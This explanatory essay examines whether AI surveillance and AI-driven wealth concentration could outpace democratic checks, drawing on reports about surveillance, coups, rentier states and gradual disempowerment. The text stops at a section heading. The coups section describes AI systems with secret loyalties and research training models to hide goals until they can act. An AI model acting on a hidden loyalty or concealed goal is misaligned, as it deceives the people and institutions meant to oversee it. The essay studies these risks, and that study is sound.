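# Can AI-driven surveillance and wealth concentration outpace audits, term limits and assemblies?

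## The powers at issue and the tools meant to check them

Power becomes concentrated when fewer people make more of the decisions that bind everyone else. This can happen in a government, as when a president takes over the work of courts and parliament, or in an economy, as when a few firms come to own what everyone else needs. Democracies try to prevent it with checks. A check is anything that can expose, limit, punish or remove those in power, such as an election, a court, an auditor or a newspaper.

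Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machine-based systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. These systems could speed up the concentration of power because they make surveillance cheaper and can do work that rulers and owners have always needed other people to do. A government needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and a company needs employees. The possibility that these people might refuse to cooperate restrains whoever is in charge. AI could reduce this dependence on cooperation while enriching the people who own the systems.

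Governments and firms can both gain power through AI. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* gives the examples of a government that turns AI and its security services on its own citizens, and an AI developer that lets everyone use its systems but keeps almost all of the economic benefit. As the second example illustrates, wide access to a technology does not by itself spread the power that comes from it.

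### Surveillance, step by step

*Surveillance* (Lyon, 2022) defines surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" to influence, manage, protect or direct people. This covers employers who time breaks and health agencies that trace infections, as well as secret police. AI surveillance automates much of that attention. It has five steps: collecting data, linking records from different sources, identifying the people in them, predicting their conduct, and acting on the result.

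All five appear in a US Border Patrol programme that two Associated Press reporters revealed in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025). Cameras along the roads, some of them inside traffic barrels, photograph passing cars. Software turns each photograph into a plate number with a location, and the agency combines its own readings with those of other agencies and private companies. Some cameras also capture the driver's face, and agents could tell whether a car was a rental. An algorithm flags unusual routes for a human to inspect. Agents then tip off a local officer, who stops the car on a pretext such as speeding or a dangling air freshener. In 2022 deputies stopped Alek Schott, a Houston man who had stayed overnight near the border for a business meeting. They held him by the roadside for more than an hour and searched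 his car, but found nothing.

AI reduces the work of surveillance more at some steps than at others. Collection depends comparatively little on AI, since phones and apps give off data whether or not anyone has a good way to analyze it. In their *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Preliminary Relief* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American advocacy groups, describe how agencies buy the resulting location and browsing records from commercial brokers. One product lets an analyst draw a shape on a map, see every tracked phone inside it and follow any one of them.

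AI lowers the cost of surveillance in the middle of the process, when collected data is combined and analyzed. It can combine location trails, web records and social media posts in different formats, and ACLU and CDT argue that it can digest in moments what would have taken dozens of analysts weeks or months. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, likewise warns that AI can assemble scattered and individually harmless data into a full picture of anyone's life. All three were taking a side in a dispute between Anthropic and the US government, but their statements are not the only evidence that AI makes this work cheaper.

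In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) stripped names and links from online profiles. They then used large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text, to search the web for the people behind them, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. On one set of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, the system correctly named 226, wrongly named 25 and gave no answer for the rest. These users had once linked their real identities in public, so they were easier to find than most people who write under a pseudonym. Lermen and colleagues stress that a skilled investigator would have recognised the same clues, but the system cut the search from hours of human work to minutes of machine time.

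Prediction gets easier in the same way, because software can compare every trip with every other trip. Acting on the prediction has changed least. In the Border Patrol programme, an algorithm helps pick which car to stop, but a deputy still has to pull it over and can refuse. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems in countries including the United States and China and found features that enable authoritarian practices under both democratic and autocratic governments.

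### Income, wealth and political power

Income is what a person or firm receives over a period, such as a year's wages, rent or profit. Wealth is what they own at a given moment, minus what they owe. A surgeon who spends her whole salary has a high income and little wealth, while a founder whose company has never paid a dividend may have enormous wealth and hardly any income.

AI can affect income and wealth at different speeds. If machines replace workers, income moves from wages to profits as the replacement happens. But shares in AI companies rise as soon as investors expect that replacement, so shareholders grow wealthier before any worker loses a job. A tax on income would miss most of that gain until the shareholders sold their shares.

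Political power is the ability to make, block or shape decisions that bind other people. A modestly paid official who can order a wiretap has some of it. Wealth turns into political power only through some channel, such as campaign money, lobbying or owning something a government cannot do without, so a rich man whom no legislator will listen to has very little. In *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI*, the security technologist Schneier (2023) describes one such channel, a loop in which the rich find gaps in the rules, profit from them, and use the influence they gain to keep the gaps open. His example is the investor Peter Thiel's use of a tax-favoured retirement account to avoid tax on $5 billion of income.

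AI companies could also gain influence less visibly, through the public budget. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by a careers-advice organisation, points out that governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work more and pay more tax. If AI companies came to supply most of the revenue, that reason would disappear even if elections continued. Companies can also gain influence without buying it. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) raises the concern that firms whose models run inside banks, hospitals and public offices take on roles that used to belong to public institutions.

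### What accountability requires

Accountability began with rulers demanding accounts from their subjects. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to count what they possessed, and royal agents recorded the results in the Domesday Books. The Dutch public administration scholar Bovens recounts this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* to show that the relationship has reversed, with authorities now owing an account to citizens.

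In its modern sense, accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose a penalty for it. In Bovens's account, an official first tells a forum, such as a parliamentary committee or a court, what he has done. The forum then questions him and passes judgement, and he may face consequences ranging from a fine to a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose a penalty, but someone must be able to. Publishing documents is therefore not enough, since nobody in particular has to read them or respond. Consulting the public before a decision is not enough either, because there is no conduct to judge yet.

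Overseers can lack either information or the power to penalise. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol tried to keep its plate readers out of court documents, and even proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing where they were. The judges in those cases could penalise an unlawful search but had no way of knowing that there was something to examine. Overseers can also have the information but no power to act on it. Sania and colleagues use the term "symbolic safeguards" for accountability processes that lack meaningful enforcement. Even a well-informed forum with real powers may struggle to find the right person to hold responsible, which Bovens discusses as "the problem of many hands". Responsibility is spread in this way when a company builds an AI system, an agency runs it and a third organisation consults it.

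Political scientists sort checks on governments by who applies them. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) separates the control that voters exercise through elections and parties from the control that legislatures, courts and oversight agencies exercise over the executive. Journalists, civil society groups and protesters uncover and publicize information and apply pressure, but they cannot impose a formal penalty, so their success depends on voters or institutions acting. Informal and formal checks often meet in court. Schott, for example, sued over his traffic stop, and his lawyers recovered some of the messages that a deputy had exchanged with federal agents and then deleted.

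Firms face roughly similar checks. Shareholders vote, regulators and courts impose fines, and reporters, employees and customers put pressure on them. The big difference is that most people affected by a company's decisions have no vote in it. Firms and governments can also check each other. Amodei refused to let the US Department of War use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance, and the department threatened to remove the company from its systems.

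### Four tools and their limits

An audit is an examination of records, conduct or a system by someone independent of the body being examined. National audit offices work under a legal mandate, regulators can order audits, and a company can commission its own, usually choosing the auditor and the scope. Audits do not themselves impose penalties. Bovens observes that audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them; parliament has to press the minister, who presses the head of the agency. An audit of AI examines an AI system, or the body that builds or uses it, while an audit with AI uses such a system to examine the records and conduct of a government or firm.

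A term limit bars a person from holding an office beyond a fixed period or number of terms. It takes effect automatically when that time is up, although an election authority or a court may have to keep the incumbent's name off the next ballot. It removes the officeholder, but the successor inherits the surveillance system, including its cameras, databases and contracts.

A legislature is an elected lawmaking assembly, such as a parliament or congress. It can change the law, withhold money, summon witnesses and, in many countries, remove the head of government. To use these powers, its members must agree to act, usually by majority, and they depend on officials and courts to carry out their decisions. Members may also support the activity they are meant to check. Tau and Burke report that in 2025 the US Congress allotted $450 million over four years to a grant program that helps local police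 buy license plate readers, some of which send data to the Border Patrol's network.

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Schneier traces the practice to ancient Greece and Renaissance Italy and calls the jury its only remnant in the United States. Members chosen this way have no campaign to fund or office to defend. But a government or legislature normally convenes the assembly and sets its question, and the recommendations usually aren't binding. By Bovens's standard, such an assembly allows participation but doesn't provide accountability unless someone with power must answer to it.

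| Tool | Reach over governments | Reach over firms |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Yes, though secrecy can keep auditors out of security agencies | Yes, where law or contract gives the auditor access |
| Term limit | Yes, for the offices that the law names | No hold on founders or controlling shareholders |
| Legislature | Yes, through laws, budgets, inquiries and sometimes removal | Yes, through laws, taxes and inquiries, but it cannot normally dismiss an executive |
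| Citizens' assembly | Usually advice only | Advice to lawmakers, or to a firm that chooses to listen |

The gap in the second row matters most for AI companies. A founder who controls a majority of shareholder votes can choose the board meant to supervise the founder, and can keep doing so for life.

### When power outpaces a check

People often complain that government is slower than technology, and they are often right. George and Klaus (2026) write in *AI and Democracy* that policy responses have historically struggled to keep up with technical change. The main US statute on government access to stored communications dates from 1986, and the ACLU and CDT note that it does not cover purchases from data brokers. But this is a lag that Congress could close this year if it chose to.

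Power outpaces a check when it becomes entrenched before the check can correct it. Power is entrenched once ordinary means can no longer remove or restrain those who hold it. The comparison is therefore between the time power takes to become entrenched and correction time, which is the time a check needs to detect an abuse, decide on a response and enforce it. 80,000 Hours describes how AI might change both times. Very rapid change could leave elections too far apart to have much influence, and once machines do the economic and military work, people who strike or rebel would have little left to withhold.

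People disagree about how likely this is. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* presents the case that the checks will lose, since AI could make governments and elites more powerful and less dependent on everyone else. Others expect power to stay contested, because rivals, voters and the press will fight to keep their share and because surveillance makes mistakes. Real targets are so rare that even a very accurate system flags many innocent people, as *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) explains. Still others think auditing can offset this shift in power, if independent examiners can find faults such as secret loyalties (hidden dispositions in an AI system to serve a particular person or group) and if AI lets auditors read government and company records faster than abuses accumulate.

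## The case that AI will free rulers and owners from democratic checks

Formal checks on rulers work only while enough people carry them out. A court has no army to enforce its rulings, and when a parliament votes to cut off money, treasury officials still have to stop paying it out. Rulers put up with these checks partly because they need the same people for everything else. People who expect AI to free rulers from the checks start from this dependence on cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, observes that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power."

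In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish people's deliberate efforts to steer a government or an economy, such as voting or boycotting a company, from the influence people have simply because governments and economies could not run without them. They suspect that being needed may matter more than voting. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Their examples include South Korea and Taiwan, where autocrats' investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy two generations later.

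Scholars disagree about what caused democracy, and this is only one explanation. If it is right, a technology that lets rulers do without people would weaken democratic checks even if nobody repealed any laws.

### Officials, soldiers and workers who could refuse

Civil servants can delay an order they think unlawful, leak it to a reporter or refuse to carry it out. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that they have this freedom because politicians cannot fully observe what officials want or do. AI makes officials easier to monitor, because governments now collect more data on their own staff, and software can merge and analyze records that used to be kept in separate systems. Leaders could then find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. Nagawa draws on cases from both democracies and authoritarian regimes, and calls for updating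 the laws that protect officials' independence.

China has already tried to automate the monitoring of its officials. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) describes the country's Zero Trust system, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. In 2019 local governments began to roll it back under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Close monitoring was therefore possible before today's AI, but officials still had enough leverage to get rid of it. Beijing might have fought harder for a system that found disloyalty instead of graft, though that is a guess.

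Rulers could also replace their officials with AI. Autocrats have usually had to choose between capable subordinates who might turn on them and loyal ones who govern badly. With software that was both capable and obedient, they would not have to choose. Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

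Democracies are moving in the same direction for more ordinary reasons. In March 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, told the civil service that nobody should spend substantial time on a task that AI could do better and faster, and his technology secretary said that the number of civil servants would fall. Monge (2026), in *Government is a messy job*, expects fewer public jobs to disappear than the headlines suggest, because officials also settle conflicts of interest and answer for the result. These are all plans or forecasts. No government has yet stopped needing officials, and Gunitsky points out that one that tried would come to depend on the engineers who ran its systems.

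An official who applies a rule also decides when applying it would be cruel or absurd. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual work, could push a free society towards despotism, partly by automating that discretion. They also worry about the opposite outcome, in which the state loses its authority because private groups with powerful AI make it look useless. That would free owners, rather than rulers, from democratic checks.

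Kulveit and colleagues argue that soldiers and police officers restrain a ruler in two ways. A government cannot badly mistreat the people its forces come from, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Both restraints weaken as fewer people are involved. An article in Lawfare argues that a commander with a largely automated police force has to win over far fewer officers to control a town or a country.

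Surveillance used to require many people. Towards the end of East Germany, its secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of about 16 million. Lionel Page (2026) calculates in *AI and democracy: friend or foe?* that this was roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. AI could do much of the listening and reading at a fraction of the cost, without any great advance in the technology. But police robots are still at an early stage, and Lian (2026) stresses in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing", because the people who enforce can still shirk or disobey.

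Workers have leverage because they are hard to do without. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Hadshar's overview for 80,000 Hours uses both examples to show how many people the leaders of a large project have had to persuade that it is at least acceptable. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar called labour a valuable good that nobody can seize. A government can imprison a programmer, but it cannot take her skill and give it to someone more obedient.

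Hadshar also explained why money has so far bought only a limited amount of labour. People have particular skills, turn down some kinds of work and cooperate poorly in very large organisations, and raising more of them takes decades. The owner of a capable AI system could buy more computing power and run more copies. Wealth would then turn much faster into the ability to get things done.

A strike would lose much of its force once machines could keep essential operations going, which might happen well before machines could do everyone's job. There is little sign of such a change in the long-run data. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American national income has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century. Economists disagree about how much of that income AI will shift to the owners of capital, so the loss of workers' leverage remains a prediction.

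### Governments that need few taxpayers

Taxpayers have leverage over a government that depends on their taxes, because it loses revenue when they earn less or refuse to pay. In a 1970 essay on Iran, Hossein Mahdavy described rentier states, which receive large payments from abroad, especially for oil. Such a state can grow without taxing its citizens, which makes it more independent of them and leaves it money to buy off pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later scholars summarized the idea as "no representation without taxation". Smith and Waldner trace this history in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* and then test the theory.

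A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies could live on their taxes much as an oil state lives on oil revenue. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that capable AI and humanoid robots would end the mutual dependence of capital and labour that has existed throughout history. Political and economic elites would then have reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no selfish reason to support a universal basic income for people who had lost their jobs. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, worth studying because it would be catastrophic even if it is unlikely. Governments are also some way from drawing most of their revenue from AI companies. In 2022 corporate taxes of every kind made up only 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

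Oil states vary more than the slogan implies. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, yet it is a healthy democracy and has saved the proceeds in a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion. It had been a stable democracy with a competent civil service for decades before it found oil. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic. Smith and Waldner add that oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that the long dictatorships in Mexico and Indonesia, both major producers, gave way to democracy at the end of the last century.

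Smith and Waldner conclude that if oil harms democracy, it does so overwhelmingly in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that it may even have helped new democracies elsewhere survive. They concede that most published studies find that oil is bad for democracy. But many of those studies use different definitions and methods, so together they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

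The hopeful reading for AI is that a country whose institutions are strong before the money arrives can keep them. That is a real objection to any claim that untaxed citizens must lose their rights, but a weaker one to the broader argument that AI will free rulers and owners from democratic checks, because oil frees a government only from its taxpayers. The Shah of Iran had vast oil revenues and still fell in 1979, which the sociologist Theda Skocpol explained by his lack of an alliance with any independent social class.

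Fear of revolt also seems to affect how rulers spend oil money. Oman and Equatorial Guinea have had similar resource income per person, and each spent decades under a single autocrat. Oman's rulers, who faced a credible threat of rebellion, expanded public services quickly, while most people in Equatorial Guinea stayed very poor. A ruler with automated police and administrators would need allies less and have less reason to fear revolt, so AI could do more damage than oil has done. But rulers of oil states have relied on human police and administrators, so the history of those states cannot show that AI would do more damage.

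### Three routes that reinforce one another

Even if most people lost their leverage, somebody would still have to gain control. Hadshar's 80,000 Hours overview describes three ways this could happen. In a power grab, someone uses AI to seize an existing institution such as a government. Economic forces could make a company or a country so rich that it could sway institutions or ignore them. Epistemic interference, which damages people's ability to know what is going on, could leave the public unable to see the danger or organise against it.

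Power grabs, concentrated wealth and public confusion reinforce one another. Whoever takes over a government or a leading company can use it to amass wealth and control information. Concentrated wealth buys political influence, which makes a power grab easier. A confused public is less likely to stop either one. People could become confused even without deliberate propaganda, because events might move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow, or people might come to rely on AI advisers that are biased towards the companies that built them.

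Hadshar illustrates the combination with an invented story. A company called Apex AI is the first to automate AI research. The US government, afraid of losing to China, puts all American AI development under a single council, where Apex holds three of the nine seats and supplies the AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could take over the council outright, but they don't need to, because their systems already shape what its members read and recommend.

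Carvalho describes an economic version of the same danger, in which governments speed up AI development by giving the industry its own lenient laws. The leading companies use this advantage to absorb much of the rest of the economy. They could then go on strike themselves by cutting off a country, or a firm they disliked, from essential software. An essay by Lazar and Cuéllar for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that AI agents could give a handful of firms unprecedented leverage over the state and give would-be autocrats precise surveillance. It also considers how such agents might relieve the pressure on democracies.

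Companies already lobby and rich people already buy influence, but other parts of this case depend on events that may never happen. In one of Hadshar's economic scenarios, a single firm or country outgrows the rest of the world combined, which would probably require a runaway acceleration in AI research and a lasting monopoly on the results. She calls the economic scenarios "quite speculative", says that epistemic interference is the least studied of the three routes, and lists reasons why power might stay distributed. In the interview with Qureshi, she said that if AI had stopped improving at the level of December 2025, she would have expected only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

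### Coups without accomplices

Mature democracies hardly ever have military coups. Soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same, so a general who tried to seize power would probably get no support. Forethought argues that AI could weaken this protection in three ways. Machines that replaced soldiers and officials could be openly loyal to whoever headed the institution. AI systems could be secretly loyal to somebody else. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves, so nobody else could match their planning, persuasion or hacking.

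Open loyalty in AI systems is hard to forbid because heads of state and chief executives have legitimate authority, and their staff are supposed to follow most of their orders. It is also hard to specify when a machine should refuse. In a constitutional crisis, for example, the president and the courts may disagree about which orders are legal. An AI system that refused too readily would be of little use, but one that always obeyed would remove the human reluctance that has often stopped unlawful orders. A war or a pandemic could also push a government to deploy such systems before anyone had settled when they should refuse.

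These risks also make each other worse. If one company's AI were far ahead of everyone else's, outside examiners would have only weaker tools to check it for a secret loyalty. If the company had also replaced most of its engineers with obedient AI systems, few people inside would be left to notice or report tampering. A few executives could then avoid scrutiny from both auditors and employees.

Forethought says that all three dangers depend on AI far more advanced than anything available when it published the report in April 2025. AI has improved a lot since then, but no country has replaced its army with machines. AI systems' loyalties, open or secret, would also matter much less unless governments and armed forces gave those systems important jobs.

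Some evidence supports parts of the argument. Researchers have already trained AI systems to hide their true goals until they can act on them, although in 2025 Forethought judged such deception basic and easy to discover. Companies also use new models internally for months before releasing them, so mildly unequal access is already normal. Gunitsky gives a stronger example from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on June 30. One department's decision was enough to remove the models from use everywhere, though nobody was attempting a coup.

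### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues describe how institutions could stop responding to people even if nobody set out to seize power. A company that keeps human managers in charge may lose business to a rival that lets AI make faster decisions. A government that keeps its human analysts may fear falling behind another country. Handing work over makes sense to each of them, and those who refuse tend to lose out. The process depends on AI eventually outperforming people in almost every role, though it doesn't require a sudden leap in technology.

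AI would change production first and then consumption. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, which gives businesses a strong reason to make what people want. People who lost their wages would also lose this influence over businesses, unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale. Ministers might still make the decisions while AI systems drafted the laws, advised on what existing law meant and carried out most of it. An oversight board might need more AI to examine those systems.

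Culture could drift in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read, a destructive idea could keep spreading after it had stopped benefiting anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably, with less crime and better public services, but have little say in how anything runs. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle even to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. At that extreme, the small elite of owners and officials would also have lost control. The earlier stages look more like concentration of power, with fewer and fewer people making decisions that everyone else has to accept.

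A healthy institution could perhaps rescue a failing one. For instance, a democratic state could tax AI profits and pay everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would restore people's incomes but make them dependent on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Citizens would lose their economic leverage over the state while it gained leverage over them. The argument seems sound, but it doesn't show that redistribution would fail, only that citizens would then depend on elections and courts to control the state. Norway's experience suggests that these can hold when the money comes from somewhere other than taxpayers.

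The pressures to adopt AI are easy to observe. AI companies already resist regulation that would cut their profits, and countries already compete over the technology. The claim that these pressures will add up to a permanent loss of human influence is a prediction. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measures that could show whether this loss is happening, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms in such scenarios, notes that these scenarios assume, openly or tacitly, uninterrupted AI progress.

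In the interview, Qureshi argued that groups who spent decades fighting for the vote would be outraged if anyone tried to take it back. This may be the most awkward objection to this view. Hadshar agreed and said she expected Americans to keep the vote. In the future she imagines, small groups inside the parties still choose the candidates, but they rely increasingly on biased AI systems owned by big technology companies, so the candidates are friendly to those companies. Hardly anyone has a job. Elections are decided by who promises the most generous state support, and voters are content because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and decide what the country should invest in. This would require the parties to hand over the choice of candidates, and voters to keep those parties in power even though they could still vote them out.

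## The case that power will stay contested

A ruler who wants to govern without people's cooperation still has to know which of them are dangerous. The political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI will always make mistakes in identifying these people, and that those mistakes cause trouble for any government that acts on them.

### The calibration dilemma

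Software that looks for opponents gives each person a score, and someone has to decide what score should bring a visit from the police. No cut-off separates organisers from everyone else, because they do many of the same things. A man who switches off his phone before travelling to the capital may be planning a demonstration, or he may just want some peace. The government can set a low cut-off and catch many innocent people along with more opponents, or set a high one that spares the innocent but misses opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

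Real opponents are rare, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a city has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 100 are organising against the government. A system that catches 90 per cent of organisers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 90 organisers and 9,999 other people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. A stricter system might catch 60 per cent of organisers and wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of everyone else. That would reduce false alarms to about 1,000 but miss 40 organisers.

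In *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, an interview with Gultasli, Anastasopoulos explained why false alarms are dangerous for the government too. People put up with authoritarian rule partly because they expect the state to leave them alone if they obey. Someone the police punish for nothing loses that reason to obey. If 1 per cent of the 9,999 innocent people in the example started organising, the city would gain about 100 opponents, more than the system had found.

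Repression makes surveillance data less reliable, so collecting more of it may not make surveillance more accurate. People who know they are being watched wear masks, use coded language and move from public posts to private chats. Chinese regional officials play down unrest to reassure Beijing, and new systems are then trained on their records. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study that measured how repression affects AI censorship in China. The AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression before, and its accuracy dropped further in crises, when people revealed what they really thought.

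Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that these pressures produce "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control around sensitive moments and then abruptly loosens it after a backlash. Their main example is China's zero-covid policy. Local officials, whom Beijing judges on keeping order, enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years. In November 2022 protests broke out across the country, and demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper so that there was no forbidden text to punish. On December 7 Beijing announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules.

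This episode shows that an overbroad system of control can provoke resistance, but it is weaker evidence about prediction errors, because people were protesting against the lockdowns themselves and the government was also under economic strain. In Anastasopoulos's other example, from Henan province, officials falsely labelled people as covid-positive to keep them from protesting over a banking scandal, which was not a statistical error. China also requires large platforms to register recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion, and to update the filings when the systems change. Anastasopoulos and Lian see in this a continual struggle over how much error to tolerate. But the registry covers algorithms that choose what people see, and those may have little in common with the ones police use to choose suspects.

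### Screening twice

A government could escape much of the dilemma by checking the 10,089 flagged people a second time. Because this check covers far fewer people than the first, it can be slower and more thorough. At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues spent on unmasking forum users, it would cost at most about $40,000. If it has the same error rates as the first check, but its errors are independent, it would still flag 81 of the 90 organisers and clear all but about 100 of the innocent people. The government would catch more organisers than with the strict single system and raise a tenth as many false alarms.

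AI systems are unlikely to make independent mistakes, though, because an innocent trip that looks suspicious to one will probably look suspicious to another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

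*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts, which are closer to what the police would need. Across 568 yes-or-no questions about events, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

A correlation of that size would remove most of the second check's benefit, though forecasting events is not the same as judging people. Suppose each check wrongly flags a share *p* of innocent people, and the correlation between their errors is *r*. The second check will then also flag *p* + *r*(1 − *p*) of the innocent people flagged by the first. With *p* at 0.01 and *r* at 0.75, that is about 75 per cent, which leaves some 7,500 false alarms. The last row of the table applies the same correlation to the organisers whom the checks miss.

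| Screening | Organisers found | Organisers missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loose check | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| One strict check | 60 | 40 | about 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Two loose checks, independent errors | 81 | 19 | about 100 | 45% |
| Two loose checks, errors correlated at 0.75 | 88 | 12 | about 7,500 | 1.2% |

A government would do better if the second check used different evidence. For example, AI could read the messages of people whose movements looked suspicious. Officers could also question them, but then the government would again depend on officers who might refuse. A more accurate system can also reduce both false alarms and missed opponents, although Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that any system needs a threshold. The Lawfare article on automated policing predicts that these systems will become more dangerous to democracy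 as they improve.

### Rulers who accept false alarms

The dilemma matters less to a ruler who doesn't mind punishing innocent people. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011), in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, modelled a dictator with poor information about his enemies and concluded that he would knowingly imprison and kill people who were not enemies. They compared the model with records of Stalin's three major repressions. Stalin's security services had targets, and VoxEU's *The dictator's approach to electoral patterns* explains that superiors judged officers on meeting them. An officer judged this way has no reason to worry about false alarms.

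Authoritarian governments can also benefit from inaccurate surveillance if people fear that it sees everything. *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, from the University of Georgia, calls this a "panopticon bluff", after the prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian want democratic activists to call the bluff by explaining how the systems work and supporting people who are wrongly flagged. But people who know that the system makes mistakes may become more careful, because it could wrongly flag them too.

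In Xinjiang, in western China, the government set a low threshold for suspicion. According to Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023), a surveillance app secretly searched 1.2 million phones in the regional capital, Urumqi, nearly 11 million times over nine months in 2017 and 2018. Police treated a range of files as suspect, including Quran readings, wedding songs and two episodes of a popular travel show. An earlier Human Rights Watch report describes a second system in the region that flagged people to officials, who sent some of them to political education camps. This surveillance fell mainly on a minority, which may help explain why it did not set off a nationwide revolt like the one against zero-covid, a policy that affected almost everyone in China.

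Whiplash also takes time. Anastasopoulos accepts that AI strengthens authoritarian control in the short run, but says its errors hurt rulers in the long run. This is a big concession, because a ruler may become entrenched before then.

### Rivals and open models

Someone could also gain power by having much better AI than anyone else. Competition makes this difficult, especially when companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An order like the one that took Anthropic's best models offline in June 2026 could not remove an open model from computers that already have it.

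Estimates put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a lag of six to seven months for hacking ability in October. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

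The open models are also useful for real work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two of them, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

A lag of a few months keeps power spread out only if those months make little difference. 80,000 Hours warns that the first developer to automate AI research could start a feedback loop, in which AI builds better AI, and pull away from its rivals. If the loop turned out to be weak, no developer could keep a big lead. A good model also needs computing power. A company with a data centre can run vast numbers of copies, while a citizen with a laptop may struggle to run one. Many of the best open models come from a few Chinese companies, which could stop releasing them.

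Wide access also creates safety risks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that releasing a dangerous model openly creates a permanent risk of misuse, because nobody can take it back. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the AI company Hugging Face used one to help protect itself during a breach. The article also gives the objection that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* cites an AISI estimate that open models now trail the frontier in hacking ability by four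 to seven months, down from six to ten, which gives defenders less time than before. If open models did serious damage, governments would have a good reason to restrict them, and that would leave the strongest AI in fewer hands.

### Self-interest and ordinary politics

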